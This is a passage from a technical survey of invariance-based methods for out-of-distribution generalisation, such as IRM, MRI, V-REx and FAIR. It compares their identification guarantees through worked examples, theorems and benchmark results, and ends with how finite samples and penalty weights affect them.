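is the same in every environment. So MRI fixes the average prediction for each label, where IRM fixes the average label for each prediction. The practical version, MRI-v1, considers only label changes proportional to the label itself, which leaves the condition that $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ is the same in every environment. This is weaker than full MRI, but it still compares environments with each other.

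It solves the two-input problem. For $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the quantity is $a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$, which is constant across environments only if $w_2 = 0$. Minimising the loss then gives $0.8X_1$. The condition is also linear in the weights, so the problem is convex, whereas the linear check leads to isolated solutions.

Huh and Baidya extend this to any number of features. Suppose the input is an injective linear mixture of invariant features $z_i$ and $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$, and the predictor is linear, with weights $w_i$ and $w_s$ on them. Then

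$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = w_i^\top\mathbb{E}[z_iY] + w_s^\top\mathbb{E}_e[z_sY].$$

The first term is the same in every environment, so $w_s$ must be orthogonal to every difference between the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[z_sY]$. With more than $d_s$ environments in general position, these differences span all $d_s$ dimensions, so $w_s$ must be zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM, but only for binary labels and Gaussian features. MRI-v1 needs neither assumption.

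The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. MRI-v1 imposes one equation for each environment after the first, and a flexible function of a continuous spurious feature can satisfy a few equations while still helping predict the label. The function's correlation with the label only has to rise at some values of the feature by as much as it falls at others.

### Shifts that break MRI

MRI also assumes that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features stay the same across environments, which IRM does not. The three-variable example violates this, since the variances of $X_1$ and $Y$ both double between the training environments. For a linear predictor $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$,

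$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = \sigma^2(v_1 + 2v_2).$$

This is the same at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $v_1 = -2v_2$, so the predictor must be a multiple of $2X_1 - X_2$. That feature is uncorrelated with the label, so the best multiple is zero. MRI-v1 therefore rejects $X_1$ and always predicts zero.

The full condition fails in the opposite way. Given $Y$, the averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $Y/2$ and $Y$ in both environments, so for every linear predictor $f$, $\mathbb{E}_e[f \mid Y]$ is the same in both environments. Full MRI therefore excludes no linear predictor, and minimising the loss gives the same result as ordinary training.

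### How MRI does on images

Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on problems that meet its assumptions. One is a new dataset of images that each superimpose a coarse and a fine wave pattern. The orientation of the coarse pattern, which they call shape, matches the label's angle 75% of the time in every environment. The orientation of the fine pattern, which they call texture, matches it 100% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and is random in testing. They also used the original Colored MNIST and a version with only 10% label noise. In that version, colour noise is 0% and 20% in the two training environments and 90% in testing.

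They tested two ways of enforcing each condition, an ordinary squared penalty and an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term that grows as long as the violation persists. The reference method is ordinary training on data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

| Method | Shape–texture accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST with 10% label noise: accuracy (%) | Same: test loss |
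|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50 | 10 | 80 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 52 | 23 | 52 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77 | 66 | 91 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 85 | 63 | 86 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 86 | 65 | 90 | 0.29 |
| Reference | 86 | 74 | 94 | 0.24 |

With the ordinary penalty, MRI-v1 is far ahead of IRMv1, but much of the gap arises because IRMv1's training often ended at the zero predictor. The augmented Lagrangian removes most of the difference in accuracy on both versions of Colored MNIST. The last column is the fairest test of the linear check, because its label noise is low enough for false solutions to exist. There IRMv1 is as accurate as MRI-v1 but has a much higher loss, as one would expect from a predictor that makes the right decisions with the wrong confidence.

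MRI-v1 did not improve accuracy on photographs. Huh and Baidya took two classes from each of two standard collections and tested on sources not used in training. On VLCS, MRI-v1 reached 71%, IRMv1 74% and ordinary training 75%. On Terra Incognita, which shows wild animals against different backgrounds, no method reached 40%. MRI-v1 had a lower test loss than ordinary training on both collections. Both IRM and MRI need the sources to overlap, and Huh and Baidya attribute the poor results to a lack of overlap.

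### Equalising the risks

A third option is to require the same risk in every environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight, not the colour noise. The idea is that if a small change between training environments alters the risk, a larger change in the same direction will alter it more. In the two-input problem this extrapolation is exact, because any predictor's risk is linear in the colour noise. The false predictor's loss rises from 0.151 to 0.167 as the colour noise goes from 0.2 to 0.25, and extending the line to a colour noise of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.38.

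Requiring equal risks therefore rules out the false predictor, and $0.8X_1$ has the lowest loss among those that remain. However, the variance of the false predictor's two risks is only 0.00007, so the weight has to exceed about 610 before $0.8X_1$ has the better objective value.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can also identify causes in linear models with Gaussian noise. Suppose the predictor has the wrong coefficient on some input, and an environment sets that input to a fixed value $x$. The risk is then a quadratic function of $x$, so it can equal the risk without the intervention for at most two values of $x$. If the risks stay equal under three different interventions on each input, every coefficient must therefore be correct. The theorem requires that the environments don't change how the label arises from its causes, including the amount of noise.

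When the noise does change, V-REx can select exactly the wrong variable. In the three-variable example, the mean squared error of $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[(v_1 + v_2 - 1)^2 + (v_2 - 1)^2\right] + v_2^2.$$

The risk is the same at both noise levels only if the bracket is zero, which requires $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$. V-REx thus predicts $Y$ from its effect $X_2$ and not from its cause. Krueger and colleagues found the same failure in the larger synthetic problems of Arjovsky and colleagues. In one version with varying label noise, the mean squared error of V-REx's coefficients on the label's effects was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the label's variance from each risk did not fix this. When only the noise in the effects varied, both methods recovered the coefficients almost exactly.

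For each example and requirement, the next table shows the linear predictor with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the requirement exactly.

| Requirement | Two binary inputs | Three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear check | $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| Full invariance | $0.8X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| MRI-v1 | $0.8X_1$ | $0$ |
| Equal risks (V-REx) | $0.8X_1$ | $X_2$ |

Only full invariance gives the right answer in both cases. The two alternatives succeed on binary inputs because they assume more about what stays constant, and they fail when that assumption is wrong. However, they are much easier to compute.

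V-REx's results on images are similar to IRM's. On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and IRM 66.9%. V-REx did better than IRM on variants where the mix of digits or shades also differed between the training environments. Under the strongest imbalances, however, IRM never beat guessing in 340 random settings, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of them. On four collections from DomainBed, a standard test suite for unseen environments, V-REx's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of ordinary training. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind the variance penalty insufficient and proposed a slightly different penalty, with a rule for choosing its weight.

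### Adding equal risks to the linear check

Another option is to add V-REx to the linear check. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in the two-input problem, the predictors that satisfy both conditions are exactly the fully invariant ones. For predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, equal risks require either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$. The false solutions of the linear check have $w_1 = 1/(2a)$ and a nonzero $w_2$, so V-REx excludes them.

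V-REx seems to account for most of the improvement in the experiments. On the version of Colored MNIST based on Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, ordinary training reached 73.3% test accuracy, IRMv1 76.8% and V-REx 82.9%. Combining the two penalties with fixed weights gave 81.6%, slightly less than V-REx alone. An optimiser that adjusts the weights during training raised this to 83.7%. Since every predictor in the idealised problem is 90% accurate, these differences must come from networks that don't read the digits perfectly.

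Chen and colleagues also tried a regression in which $Y = \sin(X_1) + 1$ and $X_2$ is irrelevant. IRMv1 and V-REx each produced a predictor that depended on $X_2$, while the combination with adjusted weights almost eliminated this dependence. But the label has no noise, so a perfect fit to the training data satisfies both conditions. The failures are therefore more likely to come from how the networks predict in regions without data than from which predictors the conditions allow.

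The combination also inherits V-REx's sensitivity to noise. In the three-variable example, no linear predictor satisfies both conditions, because the linear check accepts only $X_1$ and the zero predictor, and the risk of each doubles from one training environment to the other.

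## Does invariance across training environments carry over to unseen ones?

Full invariance gave the right answer with two binary inputs and in the three-variable example, but a learner can enforce it only on the training environments. Low worst-case risk therefore also requires that relations that are constant across the training environments are constant across all environments, and that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest worst-case risk.

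Let $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E})$ be the set of predictors that are fully invariant across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ are a subset of all environments $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, so every predictor in $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{all})$ is also in $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{tr})$. Invariance carries over to unseen environments only if $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{tr}) = \mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{all})$.

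### Why the counting argument stops at linear models

In the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, each environment restricts the coefficients further, until only the true ones remain. The theorem requires the environments to differ enough, a condition they call general position. They could not formulate an equivalent condition for nonlinear representations and prove that it holds almost everywhere.

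There are two obstacles to extending the linear theorem to a nonlinear $\Phi$. First, the linear check gives one equation per environment, but an unrestricted $\Phi$ has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so no finite number of environments would constrain them all. By the same count, even a network with a million weights would need about a million environments. Second, it is unclear what "almost everywhere" should mean. The linear theorem depends on an environment only through a finite list of numbers, the averages of products of the variables. A nonlinear $\Phi$ can depend on every detail of the distribution, and there is no standard measure on the set of all distributions over a continuous input.

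Arjovsky and colleagues had nevertheless found in experiments that two environments were often enough. They suspected that in such problems $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ can't be the same in two different environments unless $\Phi$ extracts the causal relation. Kamath and colleagues later proved something close to this for finite problems.

### Families of environments

No guarantee of invariance can cover arbitrary environments, because an unseen environment could be unrelated to those used in training. Kamath and colleagues therefore assume that a parameter $\theta$ determines each environment's joint distribution of inputs and labels, as the colour noise does in the problem with two binary inputs. They first consider the case where inputs and labels take finitely many values.

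It isn't enough for the distribution to change continuously with $\theta$. Their counterexample (Proposition 7) uses the two binary inputs again, with label noise $\alpha$ and colour noise $\beta$:

$$(\alpha, \beta) = \begin{cases} \left(0.1,\; \tfrac{6}{5}\theta\right) & \text{if } 0 < \theta \le \tfrac14, \\[2pt] \left(\tfrac{6\theta - 1}{5},\; 0.3\right) & \text{if } \tfrac14 < \theta < 1. \end{cases}$$

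Suppose the learner sees every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4. Across these environments, the colour noise ranges from 0 to 30% but the label noise stays at 10%, so $0.8X_1$ is fully invariant. Beyond 1/4, the colour noise stops changing and the label noise starts to rise. The learner cannot predict this change from the training environments, even though there are infinitely many. At $\theta = 7/12$, $X_1$ carries no information about the label, and as $\theta$ approaches 1, $X_1$ is almost always wrong. The loss of $0.8X_1$ (half the mean squared error) rises from 0.18 to 1.62, more than three times the loss of always predicting zero.

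Proposition 8 excludes such changes of direction by assuming that the probability of each input–label pair is an analytic function of $\theta$, on a connected open set of parameters. An analytic function equals a convergent power series near every point, so its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Under this assumption, almost any choice of two or more training environments gives

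$$\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{tr}) = \mathcal{I}(\mathcal{E}_{all}).$$

The proof relies on the fact that a representation of finitely many inputs can only sort them into groups. For a group $S$, let $d_S(\theta)$ be the probability that the input falls in $S$, and let $n_S(\theta)$ be the average of the label over the whole population, counting it as zero outside $S$. The average label within the group is $n_S/d_S$, and two environments agree on it when

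$$n_S(\theta_1)\,d_S(\theta_2) - n_S(\theta_2)\,d_S(\theta_1) = 0.$$

If the group's average label changes anywhere in the family, the left-hand side is an analytic function of $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ that isn't zero everywhere. The zeros of such a function have measure zero, so the change can be detected from almost every pair of environments. There are only finitely many groups, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so every false invariance can be detected from almost any single pair.

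This is a strong result for full invariance, but "almost any" is less reassuring when there are many inputs. There are $2^{100}$ possible images of 100 black or white pixels, and vastly more groups of such images. Two environments would almost certainly give some of those groups average labels that differ by too little to detect, even if no two were exactly equal.

For linear invariance, the same proposition assumes uncountably many training environments. For a fixed predictor $f$, the quantity in the linear check, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[(f - Y)f]$, is again analytic in $\theta$. But $f$ can take any real values, so there are uncountably many predictors. Each may pass the check on a different negligible set of pairs, and together these sets may cover every pair. Kamath and colleagues therefore assume that the training parameters form a set of positive measure, because an analytic function that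 is zero on such a set is zero everywhere.

That requirement covers the worst analytic family, and simpler families need fewer environments. If the probabilities are polynomials of degree at most $k$ in a single parameter, so is the quantity in the linear check. Such a polynomial is zero everywhere if it has $k + 1$ zeros, so $k + 1$ environments are enough. For two binary inputs with varying colour noise, $k = 1$ and two environments suffice. With $k = 2$, the linear check on two environments generally accepts some predictors that a third environment would rule out, whereas almost any two environments are still enough for full invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that a larger class $\mathcal{W}$ would need fewer environments, and this result supports that, at least when the inputs are finite.

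When there are infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues prove that both kinds of invariance carry over to unseen environments if the set of training parameters has positive measure. They leave open whether finitely many environments are enough for full invariance. The earlier example of a Gaussian spurious feature cut into intervals shows that finitely many are not enough in general. Gaussians with a shifting mean form an analytic family, yet such a feature can be fully invariant across any finite number of training environments but not in others.

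Gu and colleagues conjecture that no finite number of environments may be enough when $\Phi$ belongs to a nonparametric class, and the Gaussian example supports this conjecture. They also state that identifying a linear representation with $r$ outputs requires at least $r$ environments, even when the environments differ enough and $r$ is known.

### When training favours the wrong invariant predictor

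Even if all the training invariances are genuine, IRM can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues show this with two inputs that take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. $X_1$ takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. $X_2$ is $-1$ or 1 with probability $1/3 - \theta$ each, and 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. The label is $-1$ or 1, with mean

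$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = 0.3\,(X_1 + X_2) + g_\theta(X_1, X_2).$$

The correction $g_\theta$ changes with the environment, but Kamath and colleagues chose it to average to zero given either input alone. The average label is therefore $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ in every environment, while the average given both inputs changes between environments.

Both $f_1 = 0.3X_1$ and $f_2 = 0.3X_2$ are fully invariant, and no invariant predictor uses both inputs (Proposition 6). To prove this, Kamath and colleagues used a computer to check all 511 non-empty groups of the nine possible inputs. The average label is constant across environments in 37 groups and nonzero in only six of those, each of which depends on just one input. Since the family is analytic, almost any two training environments identify all the invariant predictors.

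The loss of $f_i$ is $\tfrac12(1 - 0.09\,\mathbb{E}[X_i^2])$. This gives 0.47 for $f_1$ in every environment and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$ for $f_2$:

| $\theta$ | Loss of $f_1$ | Loss of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.15$ | 0.470 | 0.4565 |
| $-0.10$ | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| $0.10$ | 0.470 | 0.479 |
| Approaching $1/3$ | 0.470 | 0.500 |

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $f_2$, whose worst-case loss is 0.5, the same as that of always predicting zero. Reweighting the training environments or minimising the largest training loss wouldn't help, because $f_2$ has a lower loss than $f_1$ in all of them. IRM selects $f_1$ only if the average $\theta$ in training is positive.

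The relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same in every environment, and because the label is binary, so is its full distribution given $X_2$. The loss changes because $X_2$ is more often zero when $\theta$ is high, and a zero carries no information about the label. Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to stay the same would exclude $f_2$, but no representation can meet that requirement if label frequencies differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the full set of environments. For example, $f_2$ would be the right choice if $\theta$ were never positive.

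### A theorem for continuous representations

With a much larger set of environments, there is no longer a choice between several useful invariances. Toyota and Fukumizu split the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contain every joint distribution in which the label has one fixed distribution given $x_1$, with no restriction on how $x_2$ relates to the label. The three-variable example lies outside this model because its label noise changes.

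They consider exact IRM in which $\Phi$ and $w$ can be any continuous functions. Their Theorem 1 states that, for squared loss, every solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of $x_1$.
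3. The feature space has more dimensions than $x_1$. (The proof needs only as many.)
4. The label has a density given $x_1$, and this density is continuous in both the label and $x_1$.

The proof first shows that $m(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1]$ has the lowest worst-case risk. For any other predictor $f$ and any environment $a$, it constructs an environment $b$ that keeps the joint distribution of $x_1$ and $Y$ from $a$ but draws $x_2$ independently of both. In $b$, $x_2$ carries no information about $Y$, so $f$ can't do better than $m$. The risk of $m$ is the same in $a$ and $b$, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least the risk of $m$ in $a$. This holds for every $a$, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least that of $m$.

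Next, Toyota and Fukumizu show that a representation can be invariant across all environments only if it ignores $x_2$. Suppose instead that, for some value of $x_1$, it gives different features for $x_2 = u$ and $x_2 = v$. With $x_1$ held at that value, let $N$ be a range of labels with probability strictly between 0 and 1. In one environment, $x_2 = u$ when the label falls in $N$ and $x_2 = v$ otherwise. In a second, these values are swapped. The features for $u$ then imply a label in $N$ with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which contradicts invariance.

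The first condition restricts exact IRM to functions of $x_1$. The third ensures that $\Phi$ can pass on all of $x_1$. The fourth is meant to make $m$ continuous, so that IRM can select it, but this also requires some control over extreme labels, because a continuous density alone doesn't make the mean continuous. Any continuous predictor with a higher worst-case risk than $m$ must differ from $m$ on some open region of $x_1$. By the second condition, at least one training environment has data in that region, so the predictor has a higher training loss than $m$.

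For classification with cross-entropy loss, Theorem 2 replaces the fourth condition and instead requires that at least two labels are possible at every $x_1$. Otherwise no suitable range $N$ exists, and the step that rules out $x_2$ fails.

Toyota and Fukumizu don't explain when the first condition holds. They note that sufficient conditions are known only for simple linear models, and describe this as an unsolved problem for all methods based on invariance. The results of Kamath and colleagues don't apply here, because the environments don't form an analytic family with finitely many parameters.

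The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the spurious features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_e$, so the length of the vector $z_e$ has the same distribution for both labels. If the learner observes the features directly, this length is an invariant representation no matter how many Gaussian environments there are. But $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ also includes environments where the length depends on the label, so the first condition fails. This failure is harmless because the length carries no information about the label in training and can't lower the loss.

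Other failures are harmful because a false invariance, such as the Gaussian feature cut into intervals, also improves the training predictions. That feature jumps between values, so the restriction to continuous functions excludes it. But replacing the jumps with slopes, and adjusting their steepness so that the label probabilities still match at every value of the feature, produces a continuous feature with the same fault. A weaker condition that allowed harmless invariances and excluded such features would be more useful, but Toyota and Fukumizu leave open how large the excess risk can be when the first condition fails.

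### Fewer possibilities when selecting variables

The problem is easier if $\Phi$ can only select among the observed variables, because $d$ variables have only $2^d$ subsets. Gu and colleagues work in this setting with FAIR, a method that trains test functions against the predictor. They assume that some unknown set of variables $S^*$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_{S^*}] = m^*(X_{S^*})$ in every environment.

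For any set of variables $S$, let $m^{(e,S)}$ be the average label given $X_S$ in environment $e$, and $\bar m^{(S)}$ the average in the pooled data. The identification condition is

$$\bar m^{(S \cup S^*)} \neq m^* \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; m^{(e,S)} \neq m^{(e',S)} \text{ for some } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr},$$

where the difference on the right must occur at values of $X_S$ that both environments reach. In other words, if adding the variables in $S$ would bias an ordinary regression, the relation between $S$ and the label must visibly change during training. In the three-variable example, adding $X_2$ causes a bias, but the best coefficient on $X_2$ alone also changes between the two training environments, so these are enough. Gu and colleagues call the condition minimal because, if it fails, another set of variables is just as invariant as $S^*$ and only more environments could tell them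 apart.

Unlike the other results on full invariance, their Theorem 2.1 covers finite data. It applies to neural networks with bounded inputs, provided the penalty weight is at least eight times the largest ratio of bias to variation between environments. With enough examples, the exact solution of FAIR's objective then uses all the variables in $S^*$ and none that would bias the regression. Its root-mean-square distance from $m^*$, up to logarithmic factors and with suitably sized networks, is of order

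$$n^{-\alpha^*/(2\alpha^*+1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per environment. The exponent depends on how $m^*$ breaks down into simpler functions. For each of those, divide the number of derivatives it has by its number of inputs. $\alpha^*$ is the smallest of these ratios.

Gu and colleagues give the example of a function of five variables built from parts with at most three inputs and two derivatives each. The hardest part has $\alpha^* = 2/3$, so the error shrinks as $n^{-2/7}$ and halving it takes about 11 times as much data. Halving the error for an unstructured function of five variables with two derivatives would take about 23 times as much.

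Ordinary regression achieves the same rate when $S^*$ is known in advance. Once $n$ is large enough, spurious relations don't slow the rate, even if they are far more complicated than $m^*$. But the constants can depend heavily on the number of variables, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximate training procedure that Gu and colleagues use in practice.

### Which unseen environments the guarantee covers

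Gu and colleagues also describe which environments FAIR's invariance carries over to. They assume a causal graph without cycles or hidden confounders, in which environments may change how the inputs are generated but not how the label is generated. $S^*$ then contains the label's direct causes, any of its direct effects that the training interventions did not change, and the other causes of those effects. The relation between $S^*$ and the label stays the same in any new environment that changes only variables already changed in training.

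A variant of the three-variable example shows why this last restriction matters. Let the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$ always have variance 1, and let only the variance of $X_1$ change in training. The best predictor from both inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \tfrac12(X_1 + X_2)$$

in every training environment. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for $X_1$ alone, so both FAIR and exact IRM should choose it. It stays optimal however the distribution of $X_1$ changes. But if a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, it is off by about 500,000. To exclude every effect of the label, the training environments must generally intervene on each direct effect that has no other direct effect among its ancestors.

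The theorem on causal graphs also excludes coincidences, in which an intervention changes the data but not the average label. Suppose $Y$ has variance 1 and $X_2 = sY$ plus noise of variance 1. The average of $Y$ given $X_2$ is then

$$\frac{s}{s^2+1}\,X_2,$$

which is $0.4X_2$ for both $s = 2$ and $s = 1/2$. Two environments with these values can't reveal that the relation is spurious, although a third with $s = 3$ would give $0.3X_2$. A criterion based on full distributions would notice the difference, since the variance of $Y$ given $X_2$ is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. Gu and colleagues point out that such coincidences have probability zero if $s$ comes from a continuous distribution.

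If the relation between $S^*$ and the label does carry over, $m^*$ also has the lowest worst-case risk. Fix the distribution of the inputs in a new environment, and let the noise around $m^*$ have variance at most $\sigma^2$ but any relation to the variables outside $S^*$. Gu and colleagues show that the worst-case mean squared error of another predictor $m$ exceeds that of $m^*$ by

$$\|m - m^*\|^2 + 2\sigma\,\|m - \tilde m\|, \qquad \tilde m = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_{S^*}],$$

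where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square size. The second term arises because the noise in a new environment can line up with whatever use $m$ makes of the other variables. It grows in proportion to that use, so even a slight reliance on spurious variables is costly. With $\sigma = 1$ and a spurious part of size 0.1, the first term is only 0.01 but the second is 0.2.

### When the invariant features determine the label

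Classification has a further problem when the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call these features fully informative in their work on the information bottleneck. They expect such features in most datasets labelled by people, since an annotator labelling a photograph of an animal usually looks at the animal and not the background. An exception would be a photograph so blurred that the annotator relies on the background too.

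Their simplest example has an invariant input $X_{inv}$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to $X_{inv}$. A spurious input $X_{spu}$ matches $X_{inv}$ with probability $p_e > 1/2$, which changes between environments. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

$$w_{inv}X_{inv} + w_{spu}X_{spu} \ge \tfrac12(w_{inv} + w_{spu}).$$

Every classifier with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$ makes no errors in training, so it is optimal in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error, even if it uses $X_{spu}$. For example, a classifier with $w_{inv} = 1$, $w_{spu} = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.75 is always right while $X_{spu}$ is 0 or 1. But if $X_{inv} = 1$ and $X_{spu} = -10$ in a new environment, the weighted sum is $-4$, which is below the threshold, and the prediction is wrong.

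Adding more environments of the same kind or enlarging the class $\mathcal{W}$ doesn't help. Given both inputs, the label is $X_{inv}$ in every environment, so the representation that keeps both is fully invariant. The classification theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu excludes this case by requiring at least two possible labels at every $x_1$.

Ahuja and colleagues generalise the example to linear mixtures of any number of features. A hyperplane in the space of invariant features determines the label, which then flips with a fixed probability $q < 1/2$. They assume that the features are bounded in training, that the invariant features leave a gap on both sides of the hyperplane, and that these features take only values seen in training when the environment is new. If new environments also contain only combinations of invariant and spurious features seen in training, both ordinary training and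 IRM achieve the lowest worst-case error. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail, so the invariance constraint makes no difference in either case.

They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest worst-case error if the invariant features can take new values. Because there is a gap between the classes in the training data, the hyperplane separating them can tilt slightly without changing any training label. All the examples in a new environment can fall between the original and tilted hyperplanes, and nothing in the training data indicates which hyperplane is correct. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the values of a linear function on even a small region determine it everywhere.

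Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck to deal with new spurious values. Among invariant predictors with low enough training risk, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. In the example with $p_e = 0.9$, keeping both inputs gives an entropy of about 1.47 bits, and keeping either one alone gives 1 bit. $X_{spu}$ alone is wrong 10% of the time, so keeping only $X_{inv}$ gives the lowest entropy without errors.

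A bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ and then flips at random 20% of the time, while a spurious bit matches the label 90% of the time in training. The spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than the two invariant bits and takes less information to keep, so only the invariance constraint rules it out.

Theorem 4 of Ahuja and colleagues covers two linear settings. In classification with fully informative features, the bottleneck succeeds with or without the invariance constraint, whereas ordinary training and IRM alone fail. This result assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise. In regression where the spurious features correlate with the label noise, IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck, given more than $2d$ environments in general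 position. Only combining IRM with the bottleneck succeeds in both settings, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when the setting is unknown. But the classification result requires the limit on training risk to be exactly $q$, which a learner wouldn't normally know.

### The guarantees compared

All the guarantees in the table below except FAIR's assume unlimited data, and none covers a soft penalty on an unrestricted representation. In that setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a bad predictor that violates invariance only very slightly. For nonlinear representations of continuous inputs, only the iCaRL theorem specifies a finite number of conditions, and to do so it assumes a particular form for the distribution of the hidden variables.

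| Data model | Class $\mathcal{W}$ | Environments needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on hidden variables, $\Phi$ of rank $r$ (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Linear | More than $d - r + d/r$, in general position | Invariance carries over |
| Binary label, Gaussian features, linear mixing (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Linear | More than $d_e$ | IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor |
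| Finite inputs and labels, analytic family (Kamath and colleagues) | All functions | Almost any two | Invariance carries over |
| The same | Linear | A set of positive measure | Linear invariance carries over |
| Infinite inputs, analytic family (Kamath and colleagues) | All functions, or linear | A set of positive measure | The same kind of invariance carries over |
| Fixed distribution of $Y$ given $x_1$, all else arbitrary (Toyota and Fukumizu) | All continuous functions | Enough to exclude every false invariance; number unknown | Exact IRM has the lowest worst-case risk |
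| Fixed mean of $Y$ given some of the observed variables (Gu and colleagues) | All functions of the selected variables | Two can be enough | FAIR recovers $m^*$ as fast as regression on the right variables |
| Linear classification, fully informative features (Ahuja and colleagues) | Linear, plus a bottleneck | No minimum number, but they must cover the invariant features | Lowest worst-case error |
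| Nonlinear mixing, exponential-family prior with $k$ statistics (Lu and colleagues) | None | $k + 1$ combinations of label and environment | Lowest worst-case risk, if the search for causes succeeds |

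## Can the objective be optimised from finite data?

Most of these guarantees assume that the objective is computed from the true distributions and solved exactly. In practice, a learner has a limited sample from each environment, and its optimiser may stop at a poor solution. Both cause problems even when the last layer is linear, and a larger class $\mathcal{W}$ makes the sampling problem worse.

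### Exact invariance in a sample

Even when two environments share the same true relation between a feature and the label, their samples will differ slightly by chance, so a last layer that uses the feature can't be exactly optimal in both. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with their two binary inputs, shape ($X_1$) and colour ($X_2$), by slightly shifting the noise levels in three training environments to imitate sampling error.

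| Environment | Original label and colour noise | Perturbed label and colour noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 10% | 24.5%, 10.5% |
| 2 | 25%, 20% | 25.5%, 19.5% |
| 3 | 25%, 30% | 25.1%, 30.2% |

Exact IRM with a linear last layer selects the correct predictor, $0.5X_1$, in the original environments but the zero predictor in the perturbed ones. A nonzero multiple of $X_1$ passes the linear check in an environment only if its coefficient equals the correlation between $X_1$ and the label there. The perturbed correlations are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no nonzero multiple passes in all three environments.

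Full invariance fails differently when the features are continuous. Feature values are unlikely to repeat in the data, so the best unrestricted last layer outputs each training example's label. Any representation that maps each example to a different value therefore satisfies full invariance exactly on the sample, and the resulting predictor has memorised the training set.

Kamath and colleagues suggest tolerating small violations of full invariance by requiring only that $w$ come within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk in each environment. They leave open how to implement this.

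### How large the penalty weight should be

IRMv1 also allows small violations, since a finite $\lambda$ means they are penalised rather than ruled out, and a lower loss can offset the penalty. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 behaves much the same in the perturbed environments as in the original ones until $\lambda$ reaches a certain size, then switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

The switch occurs because the zero predictor has no penalty. Its total loss (half the mean squared error, summed over the three environments) is 1.5, while the best alternative close to $0.5X_1$ has a loss of about 1.16 and a penalty of about 0.000036. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective value once $\lambda$ exceeds about 9,500.

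A small $\lambda$ doesn't work either, because the loss still rewards the use of colour. In the original environments, for large $\lambda$, IRMv1 gives $X_2$ a coefficient of roughly

$$\frac{1.35}{5.2 + 0.04\,\lambda}.$$

Reducing this to 0.01 takes a $\lambda$ of about 3,200, and 0.001 takes about 34,000. With sampling errors as large as the perturbations, only the reduction to 0.01 is possible.

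More data widens the range. Sampling errors in an average shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the penalty squares them, so the $\lambda$ at which the zero predictor takes over grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$. To approach the exact invariant solution, $\lambda$ should grow with $n$, but more slowly than $n$.

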